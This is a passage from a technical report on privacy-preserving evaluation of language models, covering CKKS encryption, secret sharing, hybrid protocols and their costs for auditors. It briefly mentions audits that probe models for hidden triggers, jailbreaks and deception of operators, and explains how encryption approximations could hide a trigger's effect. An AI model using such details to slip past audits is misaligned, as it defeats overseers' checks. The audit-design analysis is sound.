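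A cloud company has the machines and the bandwidth, but the auditor could reasonably object if the company sells computing power to the developer or owns part of the developer. A government institute might be acceptable when a private firm does the audit. When another branch of the same government does it, the developer would have to trust that nobody will order the two to cooperate. A university or a second audit firm is easier to keep independent but may struggle to produce and send hundreds of gigabytes of keys for each pass. If the developer and auditor come from rival countries, a third party from a neutral country is the obvious choice, provided both sides believe that party can resist pressure and keep its systems secure. The published experiments do not help with this choice because each research team controlled all the machines. Dong and colleagues rented their three servers from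 one company, which is fine for measuring speed but in a real audit would give one host all the pieces.

A dealer is easier to accept than a third computing party. It receives no shares of the weights or the inputs, and it can finish before the auditor has chosen the questions. A third party in PUMA holds two of the three shares of every shared value and has to be online during the test. The parties could run the dealer on a machine they both inspect, deliver the keys on disks, and destroy the machine afterwards. The dealer could also be a program in an enclave. The weights would then never enter the chip, but anyone who extracted the masks from it and had recorded the messages could still work out the weights. A dealer can also spoil the results, without colluding with anyone, by handing out triples in which $c$ is not $ab$.

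The survey by Li and colleagues mentions a system in which the user acts as dealer and several servers do the computing. This would not suit an audit, because an auditor acting as dealer would need data from only one server to recover the weights. Two parties can also generate Sigma's keys without a dealer by using an additional protocol. Gupta and colleagues mention this option but used a dealer in all their measurements, so their times do not apply to an audit in which the two sides cannot agree on a dealer.

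## Computing a transformer on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption does not need a dealer or thousands of rounds of messages. In its simplest use, the auditor encrypts the test inputs, the developer runs the whole model on the ciphertexts, and the auditor decrypts the answer. However, the developer has to do far more computing, and can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row before needing a computationally intensive repair step.

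### Learning with errors

The learning with errors problem is to recover the unknowns in a set of linear equations, modulo a fixed number, when each equation is off by a small random error. Without the errors, elimination would find the unknowns given enough equations. With them, elimination magnifies the errors until they hide the solution, and nobody knows an efficient method that avoids this. In encryption schemes built on this problem, the unknowns are the secret key.

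A toy version uses the modulus 10,000 and the key $s = (1, -1)$. To encrypt 1.5, the auditor multiplies it by a scale of 100 to get 150, draws random numbers $a = (6{,}789,\ 2{,}345)$ and a small error of 3, and computes $b = 150 + 3 - a \cdot s$, which is 5,709 modulo 10,000. The ciphertext is the pair $(a, b)$. The auditor can use the key to compute $a \cdot s + b = 4{,}444 + 5{,}709 = 10{,}153$, which is 153 modulo 10,000 and represents 1.53.

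The error remains in the last digit. CKKS, the scheme most encrypted transformers use, treats it as rounding error, which usually has little effect on a neural network's output. In CKKS, $a$, $b$ and the key are polynomials, usually with 65,536 coefficients each. One ciphertext therefore contains tens of thousands of equations, and the problem of recovering the key from them is called ring-LWE.

### Slots, levels and bootstrapping

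A polynomial of that size can hold 32,768 complex numbers, or 65,536 real numbers in the variant that *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses. Each number has its own slot. Adding two ciphertexts adds the numbers in matching slots, and multiplying a ciphertext by another ciphertext or by an unencrypted vector also works slot by slot. A rotation shifts all the numbers by the same number of slots. Every operation acts on all the slots at once, so to isolate one number the developer has to multiply by a vector with a 1 in that number's slot and 0s everywhere else.

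Multiplying two ciphertexts, $(a s + b)(a' s + b')$, produces a term in $s^2$, and rotating a ciphertext leaves it under a rotated key. Neither result matches the auditor's key $s$, so the developer converts it back with key switching, using special public keys that the auditor supplies in advance. Key switching makes these operations slower. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* reports that multiplying two ciphertexts takes six times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted vector, and that rotating a ciphertext takes 24 times as long as rotating an unencrypted vector. For BERT-base with 128 tokens, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* that the key-switching keys take up 20 GB, about twice as much as the encoded weights.

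Multiplication also squares the scale, as it does with secret shares. In the toy version, the product of two numbers scaled by 100 is scaled by 10,000. CKKS restores the scale by dividing the ciphertext by the original scale, which shrinks the modulus by the same factor. A fresh ciphertext may have a modulus of more than 1,700 bits and lose 40 to 60 bits at each multiplication. A ciphertext's level is the number of multiplications it has left. At level zero, the developer can still add but no longer multiply. A larger starting modulus would allow more multiplications, but it weakens the encryption unless the polynomials also get longer, which slows every operation.

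Bootstrapping restores the levels without the secret key. In the toy version, $a \cdot s + b$ came to 10,153, and reducing it modulo 10,000 gave 153. If the developer now declares the modulus to be a trillion, the same ciphertext decrypts to 10,153, which is the message plus an unknown multiple of the old modulus. The developer removes that multiple by evaluating a sine wave with a period of 10,000. Adding whole periods doesn't change a sine, and near zero the sine is almost a straight line, so the result is 152.8. In practice, the developer evaluates a polynomial that approximates the sine, with linear transformations before and after it to move the numbers from the coefficients into the slots and back.

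According to *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, bootstrapping takes more than 100 times as long as a multiplication. It also uses up many of the levels it restores. With the settings in *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), bootstrapping uses 15 levels and leaves 13 for the model. Its inputs have to lie between −1 and 1 because precision falls quickly outside that range. Much of the design work in this field therefore goes into keeping numbers small and bootstrapping as few ciphertexts as possible.

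### An encrypted vector times a weight matrix

A matrix product needs sums across slots, which the developer can get only by rotating. The standard method, which Fan and colleagues use, cuts the unencrypted weight matrix $A$ into diagonals that wrap around at the edge:

$$Ax = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} D_k(A) \odot \rho^k(x).$$

Here $D_k(A)$ is the diagonal that starts $k$ places to the right of the top left corner, $\rho^k$ rotates the encrypted vector $k$ places to the left, and $d$ is the size of the matrix. Suppose that

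$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 4 & 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 & 9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = (2, 1, 3).$$

| $k$ | Diagonal of $A$ | Rotated $x$ | Product, slot by slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 5, 9) | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 5, 27) |
| 1 | (2, 6, 7) | (1, 3, 2) | (2, 18, 14) |
| 2 | (3, 4, 8) | (3, 2, 1) | (9, 8, 8) |
| Sum | | | (13, 31, 49) |

The sum is $Ax$. The developer never learned $x$, and the whole product used up one level, because the multiplications happen side by side.

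For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this would take 4,095 rotations. The developer can avoid most of them by rotating $x$ by only 0 to 63 places, multiplying each rotated copy by diagonals shifted beforehand, and summing the products in 64 groups. It then rotates each group's sum by a multiple of 64 places. This takes 126 rotations in total, and shifting the unencrypted diagonals takes little compute.

### Functions as polynomials

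With only addition and multiplication, the developer can evaluate only polynomials, so it has to replace softmax, SiLU and normalization with polynomials, or series of polynomial steps, that approximate them over some interval. Two parties with secret shares can compare a number with a threshold and choose a formula based on the result. Under CKKS, the comparison itself needs a polynomial approximation, and Fan and colleagues avoid the comparison by using one polynomial for the whole interval.

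The wider the interval, the higher the degree has to be. For a function on an interval of length $2h$ and a permitted error $\tau$, Fan and colleagues quote a standard bound: a degree of

$$d \ge h\left(\frac{C_f}{\tau}\right)^{1/s}$$

is enough, where $C_f$ and $s$ depend on how smooth the function is. If the interval doubles, so does the degree that the bound asks for. (Very smooth functions need less.) A polynomial of degree $d$ takes about $\log_2(d+1)$ levels and a number of ciphertext multiplications that grows with $\sqrt{d}$. With a maximum error of $2^{-12}$, the SiLU polynomials in Fan and colleagues' system, THEMIS, have an average degree of 64, and those for the first normalization in each layer have an average degree of 251.

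For softmax, THEMIS and several other systems rely on an identity that turns the softmax of small scores into the softmax of scores twice as large:

$$\text{softmax}(2x)_i = \frac{\text{softmax}(x)_i^2}{\sum_j \text{softmax}(x)_j^2}.$$

The developer can compute a softmax by dividing the scores by $2^k$, approximating the exponential on a short interval, and then squaring and normalizing $k$ times. For example, if the scores are 2 and 0 and $k = 1$, the softmax of the halved scores, 1 and 0, is (0.731, 0.269). Squaring gives 0.534 and 0.072, and dividing by their sum gives (0.881, 0.119), the softmax of 2 and 0. Most layers of Llama-3-8B need two rounds of squaring and normalizing, and the last layer needs five. The sum in the denominator is a single number per row, so the high-degree polynomial and the bootstrapping it requires apply only to a small, separate ciphertext. The developer subtracts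 a fixed bound, measured in advance on ordinary text, instead of finding the largest score.

### Taming the outliers

Every slot goes through the same polynomial, so a single huge activation means that polynomial must cover a wide interval and have a high degree. Large language models do produce huge activations. In Llama-2-7B, Park and colleagues found inputs to the normalization steps as large as 2,244. They reduced the range with two techniques that don't require retraining.

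The largest values occur when the model processes certain special tokens for the first time. Park and colleagues put a fixed prefix of such tokens in front of every prompt, so that these values occur there. The prefix contains nothing secret, so the developer can compute its attention keys and values once, without encryption, and reuse them. The prefix reduced the largest normalization input from 2,244 to 7.65, the largest SiLU input from 23 to 10.8, and the largest softmax input from 39 to 33.

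Other outliers always appear in the same few coordinates of the hidden state, the vector that passes from layer to layer. To reduce them, Park and colleagues multiply the hidden state by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates it without changing its length, and build the inverse rotation into the neighbouring weights so that the model's output stays the same. This geometric rotation is unrelated to shifting slots. A suitable rotation spreads an outlier across several coordinates, turning (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), for example. At the end of the feed-forward step, the largest output was 311 in the original model, 12 with the prefix, 15 with the rotation and 1.9 with both.

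These measures keep the numbers in range for typical text, but auditors often send unusual text. Fan and colleagues measured their ranges on two general text collections, WikiText-2 and C4, and widened them by a factor of 1.2, which they note does not guarantee that every input stays inside. A high-degree polynomial can reach enormous values outside its interval, and a developer who sees only ciphertexts cannot tell when this happens. A rare trigger phrase or a jailbreak made of strange characters might therefore produce nonsense under encryption where the ordinary model would produce the behaviour the auditor is looking for. An auditor would want ranges measured on material like its own tests, but it would have to reveal that material or measure the ranges under protection.

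The approximations do little damage to a model's predictions on ordinary text. Park and colleagues simulated CKKS errors in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and found that 12 bits of precision left perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, unchanged. In an unencrypted test in THEMIS, the polynomials raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79 on eight short samples. Fan and colleagues report only that the encrypted model predicted the expected next token in three runs on one test case.

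### Unencrypted and encrypted weights

In all these calculations, the weights are unencrypted on the developer's machine and stay secret only because they never leave it. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes this arrangement as protecting the developer's weights.

If the developer has to send out the weights, it must encrypt them too, and every product with a weight matrix becomes a product of two ciphertexts. In *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, multiplying an encrypted 128 by 768 matrix by a 768 by 768 weight matrix took 0.275 seconds with unencrypted weights and 1.259 seconds with encrypted ones, or 4.6 times as long. An auditor who wants to hold one fixed set of encrypted weights faces this slowdown in every layer.

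The whole model would slow down by less than that, because the attention scores and non-linear functions involve only encrypted numbers whether or not the weights are encrypted. In THEMIS, products with weights take roughly half of the 11 seconds for a middle layer. If that half took 4.6 times as long, the layer would need about 30 seconds, and a full pass through Llama-3-8B would take about 17 minutes instead of six. This rough estimate is probably too low, because encrypted weights would also require more bootstrapping. The standard method for multiplying two encrypted matrices uses three levels, whereas Park and colleagues need only one when the weights are unencrypted.

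Storage is another obstacle. Gong and colleagues note that a 16-bit weight grows about 110 times when the developer encodes it for multiplication under a 1,763-bit modulus. Encryption doubles that size, because a ciphertext has two polynomials and an encoded weight has one. The weights of an eight-billion-parameter model would therefore grow from 16 GB to about 3.5 TB. Weights encrypted at a lower level would take less space, but nobody seems to have run a model of this size with all its weights encrypted.

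### From BERT to Llama

NEXUS (2024) ran BERT under encryption from start to finish, without retraining the model or exchanging any messages between input and output. THOR (2025) arranged the data by diagonals, which filled the slots better, and ran BERT-base on one GPU in ten minutes. MOAI (2025) arranged the data so that each step's output was already in the form the next step needed, which saved many rotations. *EncryptedLLM* (De Castro, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) used GPUs to run GPT-2 more than 200 times as fast as on a CPU.

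| System | Model | Encrypted tokens | Hardware | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-base | 128 | 1 A100 | 602 s |
| MOAI | BERT-base | 128 | 1 H200 | 141 s |
| MOAI | Llama-3-8B | 8 | 1 A100 | 225 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 128 of 4,096 | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s |
| THOR's layout, adapted | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 H100 | 1,652 s |
| THEMIS | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 H100 | 366 s |

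Only the last two rows allow a fair comparison, since Fan and colleagues ran both on the same machine with the same settings. When they moved THOR's layout from BERT to Llama, they found a bottleneck in preparing the weights, before any encrypted arithmetic. The developer has to convert each diagonal of weights into a polynomial before multiplying a ciphertext by it, and this layout needed 425,984 such polynomials per layer. They did not all fit in memory, so the program regenerated them each time. This took 28 of the 44 seconds needed for a layer's matrix products, while rotations took six.

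THEMIS arranges the data so that one converted diagonal can be reused for several ciphertexts. In the first layer, this cut the time spent preparing the weights from 30.3 seconds to 1.1. The encrypted arithmetic became only 2.4 times as fast, so a developer with enough memory to store THOR's polynomials would see a smaller speedup than the overall factor of 4.5.

Park and colleagues save time by encrypting only the end of the prompt. The developer processes the first 3,968 tokens unencrypted and the last 128 under encryption. The encrypted tokens still attend to all the earlier ones, but multiplying by an unencrypted key or value takes much less computation than multiplying by an encrypted one. This would suit an audit in which a long, harmless document comes before a short secret question, but not a test whose scenario is itself secret, such as a staged opportunity for the model to deceive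 its operators.

Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, count 20 systems that run language models of up to eight billion parameters under CKKS. Only a fifth of them run a standard model, without retraining or substitute functions, and keep the whole prompt encrypted. An auditor needs both, because it wants to test the developer's model and not a version adapted for encryption. Encrypted inference takes roughly 10,000 times as long as ordinary inference, according to the survey. Gong and colleagues estimate that BERT-base with 2,048 tokens needs more than 700 GB of memory for encoded weights and 110 GB for encrypted activations, so it requires several graphics processors. Dividing each ciphertext between two processors made their computation 2.25 times slower, because the processors had to exchange data constantly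 during key switching. By keeping related data on the same processor, they made four processors 3.86 times as fast as one.

### Generating text

The times above are for one pass over a prompt, which produces one token of the answer. A transformer normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid repeating work for each further token. Under encryption, this cache consists of ciphertexts and grows by one token at every step. The layouts of THOR and MOAI assume a fixed size, so without a new layout the developer would have to process the whole text again for each token.

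Yu, Soto and colleagues built Cachemir for this task. It packs the keys of several tokens into one ciphertext in alternating slots and spreads each value vector over several ciphertexts. With this layout, adding a token takes almost no computation, and the attention output is already in the order the next layer needs. A single token's vector of 4,096 numbers fills only an eighth of a ciphertext with 32,768 slots, so Cachemir stores several copies of the vector in it and multiplies them by different diagonals at once. Yu, Soto and colleagues report that Cachemir takes less than 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on a graphics processor.

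Yu, Ding and colleagues report that the non-linear functions take more than 70 per cent of the time per token once the matrix products are reduced to single vectors. In softmax, the exponential applies to many numbers in a narrow range, which suits CKKS. The reciprocal applies to only one number per attention head, but over a wide range, so the developer has to bootstrap a ciphertext repeatedly while most of its slots are empty. For such functions, ROSETTA uses TFHE, a homomorphic scheme that encrypts one number at a time and can look up a table entry during bootstrapping. The table's entries are the coefficients of a polynomial. The developer shifts them by the encrypted number, which brings the right entry to the front without revealing which one it was.

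One table of 2,048 entries gives only about 11 bits of precision. ROSETTA uses four tables for different parts of the range and stores a short straight line in each entry instead of a constant. Yu, Ding and colleagues illustrate the gain with very small tables for $1/x$ between 0.1 and 2. At $x = 0.22$, where the true value is 4.55, a single table of four constants gives 2.96, while two tables of four lines give 4.57. In simulations with Llama-3-8B, ROSETTA raised perplexity by 1.6 per cent on average, compared with 30 per cent for PEGASUS, an older system that uses single tables throughout. The softmax methods of NEXUS and MOAI failed altogether at the input ranges found in models of this size.

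ROSETTA takes 5.2 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B on an A100 with 512 tokens of context, not counting the first pass over the prompt. Cachemir took 8.2 minutes in the same comparison, about five times as long as its own paper reports, although the two papers share three authors. Yu, Ding and colleagues reimplemented Cachemir in their own software for the comparison and added up the times of its separate parts, so different hardware, software or settings could explain the gap. Park and colleagues' method takes 33 seconds per token on eight processors. A 500-token answer would take four and a half hours at that speed and 43 hours at ROSETTA's. These speeds are practical for an audit that scores prompts or reads one-word answers, but not for one that has to follow long chains of reasoning.

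### Shared results and the future of lattices

Approximate decryption creates a security flaw that exact schemes do not have. In 2021 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that a decrypted CKKS result can reveal the secret key to anyone who also has the ciphertext. In the toy version, suppose the auditor tells the developer that the result was 153. The developer has $a$ and $b$, subtracts 5,709 from 153 and gets 4,444 modulo 10,000, so it knows that $6{,}789\,s_1 + 2{,}345\,s_2 = 4{,}444$. This equation contains no error, because the 153 already includes it. One full CKKS result gives as many such equations as the key has coefficients, so the developer can use elimination to solve for the key.

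The known remedy is for the auditor to add fresh random noise to a result before sharing it, enough to hide the original error. This reduces precision somewhat, and the more results the auditor shares, the more noise it needs. Raw scores, sent so that the developer can check the auditor's work, give the developer equations for recovering the key, while a report that the model answered 62 questions out of 100 does not. With the key, the developer could read every encrypted test question it had stored. If the weights are encrypted as well, the auditor has both the ciphertexts and the results, and could use them to recover the key that protects the weights. The two sides therefore have to add the noise as part of every joint decryption.

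Even with this remedy, secrecy depends on ring-LWE remaining hard to solve. Ring-LWE is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and nobody has proved that it is hard. A single secret share, by contrast, reveals nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. Many CKKS systems use keys made mostly of zeros, which reduces the computation needed for bootstrapping but gives an attacker more structure to exploit. Designers choose the other settings to compensate, usually aiming for 128-bit security against known attacks.

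The main US standards for cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers rely on a close relative of ring-LWE, and cryptographers spent years looking for attacks on them before they were adopted. That scrutiny is only partial evidence that CKKS is secure, because the standards use much smaller numbers, and an attack could work on one but not the other. The standard for encryption uses a 12-bit modulus, while CKKS may use a modulus of 1,763 bits.

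If somebody finds a better attack, developers and auditors can switch to larger settings for new audits, but they cannot recall ciphertexts that the other side has already stored. An auditor who encrypts only its questions risks exposing a test set that will probably be out of date by then, whereas a developer who hands over encrypted weights needs the problem to stay hard for as long as those weights are worth stealing.

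## Two-party protocols that combine encryption and secret sharing

A developer and an auditor who cannot agree on a helper can make their own multiplication triples with oblivious transfer, but they must then exchange a lot of data to compute matrix products. Hao, Li and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Iron* for 128 tokens passing through a 768 by 768 weight matrix. SIRNN, an older system built on oblivious transfer, exchanged 4,920 MB and took 110 seconds. Their own method, which used homomorphic encryption, exchanged 15 MB and took 1.7 seconds.

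Running the whole model under encryption avoids this traffic, but the polynomials and bootstrapping make it slow. A hybrid protocol therefore uses encryption only for the matrix products and secret sharing for softmax, the activation function and normalization.

### One layer, step by step

The auditor creates the encryption keys and keeps the secret one, and the weights stay unencrypted on the developer's machine. Between operations, the two sides hold secret shares of the activations. In the earlier example, which works modulo 4,096, the activation is 24, and the auditor's share is 1,120 and the developer's is 3,000. This time the developer does not split its weight, 36, into shares.

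| Step | What the auditor sees | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The auditor encrypts its share and sends it | Its share, 1,120 | A ciphertext it cannot read |
| 2. The developer adds its own share, 3,000, and multiplies by 36 | Nothing | A ciphertext of 864, which it cannot read |
| 3. The developer subtracts a random mask, 2,666, and sends the result back | A ciphertext | Its mask, which becomes its new share |
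| 4. The auditor decrypts | 2,294, its new share | Nothing |
| 5. Both truncate their shares and run the MPC protocol for the activation function | Random-looking messages and a fresh share | Random-looking messages and a fresh share |

Step 4 gives the two sides the same shares of 864 as Beaver's method did, but without using a triple. After step 5, the auditor encrypts its fresh share and the next matrix product begins. At the end of the model, the developer sends its share of the output to the auditor, so only the auditor learns the answer.

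The mask protects the weights. Without it, the auditor would decrypt 864, and if it knew the activation was 24, it could divide to get the weight, 36. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the same attack needs 4,096 independent token vectors and some linear algebra, so 32 prompts of 128 tokens could be enough. The auditor would often know the activations, because it could apply the activation function to one unmasked product to get the input to the next. Hao and colleagues point out a leak of this kind in THE-X, another system from 2022, where the client sees the inputs to every non-linear layer.

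If the mask is uniformly random, every decrypted value from 0 to 4,095 is equally likely, whatever the weight. The developer must draw a new mask each time, because an auditor who received two results with the same mask could cancel the mask by subtracting one result from the other.

All the systems in this section assume semi-honest parties. An auditor who encrypts a different number in step 1 can shift the activation by any amount, and these protocols would not detect it.

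### Packing matrices into ciphertexts

The systems differ in how they pack a matrix into ciphertexts. Iron puts the numbers in the coefficients of a polynomial, not in slots, and lets polynomial multiplication do the adding. Suppose the weights are (3, 5) and the input is (2, 4), so the result should be 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The auditor encrypts $2 + 4t$, and the developer multiplies it by $5 + 3t$, with the weights in reverse order:

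$$(2 + 4t)(5 + 3t) = 10 + 26t + 12t^2 .$$

The middle coefficient is the answer, and the developer computed it without any rotations. The outer coefficients are by-products, but an auditor who knew its input and could read them would get both weights by division, 10/2 and 12/4. The developer therefore has to mask every coefficient.

The by-products also waste space. *BOLT* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared packing methods for one attention head of BERT-base with 128 tokens. Iron's packing needed 56 ciphertexts for the inputs and results of a product. BOLT packs whole columns into slots and fills every slot, which reduced this to 13 ciphertexts but required 43 rotations. Pang and colleagues argue that this is a good trade because hardware can speed up computation more easily than communication. BumbleBee, a system from Ant Group, keeps Iron's coefficient packing but merges several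 sparse result ciphertexts into one before sending them, which also adds computation.

*Nimbus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reverses the roles by having the developer encrypt the weights under its own key and send them to the auditor once, before the first question. For each product, the auditor multiplies the encrypted weights by its unencrypted share, subtracts a mask and returns the result. The developer decrypts this result and adds the product of the weights and its own share, which it computes without encryption. Each product takes one message instead of two, but the auditor must store 180 or 720 MB of encrypted weights for each linear layer of BERT-base.

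In Nimbus, the mask protects the auditor, because the developer knows the weights and could otherwise recover the auditor's share from the product. Only the encryption protects the weights, so the developer risks exposing them if the encryption is later broken. In the older arrangement, the auditor already holds the key and receives only masked products, so breaking the encryption later would not help it. A developer with valuable weights has good reason to insist on the older arrangement, even though it is slower.

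### Moving between ciphertexts and shares

Iron and BumbleBee encrypt numbers from the same power-of-two ring that their MPC protocols use, so a decrypted result is already a valid share. Schemes with slots, such as those in BOLT and EncFormer, need a different modulus, which makes conversion harder. Suppose the two sides hold 7,000 and 3,150, which are shares of 150 modulo 10,000. If each side reduces its share modulo 4,096, the shares add up to 1,958 instead of 150, because the original sum wrapped around at 10,000, which is not a multiple of 4,096. The parties have to use a secure protocol to check for this wraparound and correct it, much as they do in truncation.

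Each conversion to secret shares and back also does the job of bootstrapping, because the auditor's newly encrypted ciphertext has all its levels available. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared its hybrid system with two fully encrypted ones on BERT-base, using the same encryption software. The hybrid took 180 seconds on a local network, while THOR took 623 seconds, including 338 for bootstrapping, and Powerformer took 344. However, the hybrid's MPC part used CrypTen, which normally gets its triples from a dealer, so two parties without a dealer should expect a smaller advantage.

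Designers have tried to convert between encryption and secret shares less often. In BOLT, the developer multiplies the encrypted queries by the encrypted keys, whereas Iron first converts them to shares. *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) describes BLB, a system that fuses neighbouring linear operations so that the parties convert only when a non-linear function requires it. The fused operations produce longer numbers, which CKKS can scale back down. BLB was the first system with a secure conversion between CKKS and secret shares, and it exchanged 21 times less data than BOLT.

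A standard layer needs at least four conversions in each direction, for softmax, GELU and the two normalization steps. Zhu and colleagues reduced the size of each one. A CKKS slot holds a complex number, but earlier conversions used only the real part. EncFormer puts a second value in the imaginary part, which reduces the traffic for a pair of vectors from 21 MB to 10.5 MB. Discarding unused levels before sending reduces it further, to 6.4 MB.

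Converting more ciphertexts into shares than necessary can be faster. For GELU, EncFormer converts three times the minimum number. The developer first evaluates two candidate polynomials under encryption, so the MPC protocol only has to select the right result. Zhu and colleagues found that this saves time on slower networks but makes little difference on a local one.

### Cheaper functions and altered models

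Once encryption had made the matrix products manageable, the non-linear functions became the main expense. In Iron they took 76 to 84 per cent of the running time and close to 90 per cent of the communication. Li, Yang and colleagues reimplemented Iron and measured it alongside BumbleBee and Nimbus, for one layer of BERT-base with 128 tokens:

| Operation | Iron | BumbleBee | Nimbus |
|---|---|---|---|
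| Products with weights | 278 MB, 8 rounds | 55 MB, 8 rounds | 32 MB, 4 rounds |
| Softmax | 689 MB, 110 rounds | 354 MB, 70 rounds | 115 MB, 60 rounds |
| GELU | 284 MB, 65 rounds | 185 MB, 46 rounds | 53 MB, 24 rounds |

Some of the savings come from approximating GELU more efficiently. GELU can be written as $\tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}x\,\text{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$, where erf is a standard S-shaped function, and the second term is the same for $x$ and $-x$. BOLT therefore approximates only the positive half, using a degree-four polynomial rearranged to need two secret multiplications instead of three. The average error is about 0.001.

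Other optimizations change the model. BOLT can rank input tokens by their attention scores and drop the less important ones partway through. That may be fine for classifying film reviews, but it is unsuitable for an auditor searching for a hidden trigger, because the dropped tokens could include the trigger.

Nimbus uses simpler polynomials that are accurate for common inputs but less so for rare ones. Li, Yang and colleagues measured the inputs on 512 tokens of training text and found that GELU's were rarely positive, so they replaced GELU with $x$ for inputs above about 0.2. An input of 1 then gives 1 instead of 0.84. The average score on eight language tasks fell only from 83.12 to 82.53, and a little retraining raised it to 83.04. However, an auditor's unusual prompts may well produce more of the rare inputs than these tasks do.

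EncFormer goes further by replacing softmax with $(x+c)^5/R$, where $c$ and $R$ are public constants, and replacing the measured spread in normalization with another constant. Softmax then takes three multiplications of secret values, and normalization takes no communication. But the developer has to retrain the model for each task, and the protocol treats the normalization parameters, which are part of the weights, as public. On three language tasks, accuracy was 0.65 to 2.5 percentage points lower than the standard model's.

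BumbleBee left the average score almost unchanged, at 83.11 compared with 83.12 for the original model. It has also run LLaMA-7B, at about eight minutes per token on ordinary processors, while the other systems' main tests go no larger than BERT-large or GPT-2. An auditor who wants to test the developer's actual model should assume BumbleBee's speed and expect only part of the later speedups to be available.

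### Why distance matters

Zhu and colleagues compared hybrid systems under several network conditions, taking the earlier systems' figures from those systems' own papers. The times are for one pass of BERT-base over 128 tokens, and the network descriptions give bandwidth and round-trip time. Iron's row comes from a reimplementation by Pang and colleagues.

| System | 1 Gbit/s, 0.3 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 4 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 80 ms | Data exchanged |
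|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | – | – | 216 min | 281 GB |
| BOLT | 15.5 min | 77.9 min | 122.7 min | 63.6 GB |
| BumbleBee | 4.3 min | 11.6 min | 21.3 min | 5.8 GB |
| BLB | 2.5 min | 6.6 min | 13.2 min | 3.0 GB |
| EncFormer | 2.1 min | 4.6 min | 8.9 min | 2.2 GB |

The table has no row for Nimbus because Li, Yang and colleagues tested it over different network connections. They timed a single layer over a 3-gigabit link with a 1-millisecond ping and a 400-megabit link with a 10-millisecond ping. Nimbus ran the layer 2.7 to 4.7 times as fast as BumbleBee did.

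The data figures are rough. Those from Zhu and colleagues leave out the conversions, which add about 10 per cent for EncFormer. Pang and colleagues report that BOLT needs 10.9 times less communication than Iron, or about 26 GB, with all their optimizations, presumably including the dropped tokens. Iron's 281 GB seems to be due in large part to its older building blocks. In the reimplementation by Li, Yang and colleagues, which used newer oblivious transfer, the operations in the earlier table come to about 15 GB for all 12 layers.

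Even on the fast network, EncFormer takes almost 30,000 times as long as ordinary inference on the same graphics processor. Distance then adds two separate delays. At 100 megabits per second, 2.2 GB takes about three minutes to transfer, and a better line would shorten this. The other delay is waiting. Between the last two networks in the table only the round-trip time changes, and EncFormer slows down by 4.3 minutes, which corresponds to about 3,400 round trips. (Zhu and colleagues count seven interactive steps per layer, so each step must involve many messages. They also calculated the network delays from message counts instead of measuring them over a real link.)

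More bandwidth does not remove the delay from network round trips. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between London and San Francisco takes at least 86 milliseconds. An auditor can spread this delay across many questions by running them in parallel, since they can share the same rounds. However, 100 questions would still need 220 GB of data, which takes about five hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Running questions in parallel also does not speed up a single long answer. By the same calculation, a 500-token answer from GPT-2 would involve about a day of network delay at a latency of 80 milliseconds, plus computing time.

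The auditor could avoid most of this by putting its machine close to the developer's, for example in an independent data centre in the same city. The machine would need to be large, since Li, Yang and colleagues gave each side 64 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory. The auditor's staff could operate it from abroad, because only questions and answers would travel the long distance. But the machine holds the secret key and the test questions, so whoever seizes it can read the whole test. A domestic auditor might accept that risk, but an auditor working for a rival government probably would not want its machine in the developer's country and would have to accept the slow connection.

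Full encryption may be the better choice for a remote auditor, because distance hardly affects its speed. On a local network, EncFormer is slightly faster than the fully encrypted MOAI, which took 141 seconds for BERT-base on a newer graphics processor. Over a link with 80 milliseconds of latency, EncFormer takes almost four times as long as MOAI.

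## What private inference costs

The running times in the earlier sections were measured on different machines, networks and models, and under different trust assumptions, so comparing them does not show which system is fastest. Das and colleagues addressed this problem in an October 2026 study of 62 systems, covering papers from 2022 to July 2026. They examined which published figures can be compared directly, where the speedups came from, how large the models have become, and what resources the same methods would need for production-size models.

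### One comparable pair out of 1,891

Each paper has a card that records the model, the protection offered, any changes to the model, what the cost figures include, and the baseline. Every one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems was then checked on eight points: what the system protects, the threat model, the workload, fidelity to the original model, batching, the network, whether the cost includes preparation, and completeness of reporting. On each point, a pair can match, conflict or lack the necessary information, and one conflict makes the comparison invalid.

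BOLT and BumbleBee are both two-party hybrids that run BERT-base, and other papers often compare them. Although they match on six points, Das and colleagues treat the pair as undecided because the BOLT paper does not state whether its cost is an average over a batch, and the BumbleBee paper gives the number of rounds only for separate components.

Of the 1,891 pairs, 1,798 conflict on at least one point, 92 are undecided and one passes. The total somewhat exaggerates the problem because it includes pairs with different workloads, such as a text classifier and a text generator, which are not expected to have comparable running times. But of the 395 pairs with the same kind of workload, 339 still conflict, mostly over the threat model or changes to the model. Only 55 are undecided because information is missing, so better reporting alone would not make most of these results comparable.

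NEXUS and Euston are the only pair that passes, because Euston's designers reimplemented NEXUS for their own tests. The two teams still disagree about whether the total time should include the user's preparation. *Breaking Euston* describes an attack on the step in which Euston compresses the masked inputs to save bandwidth. The attack lets the model's owner recover the private inputs, which in an audit would be the test questions.

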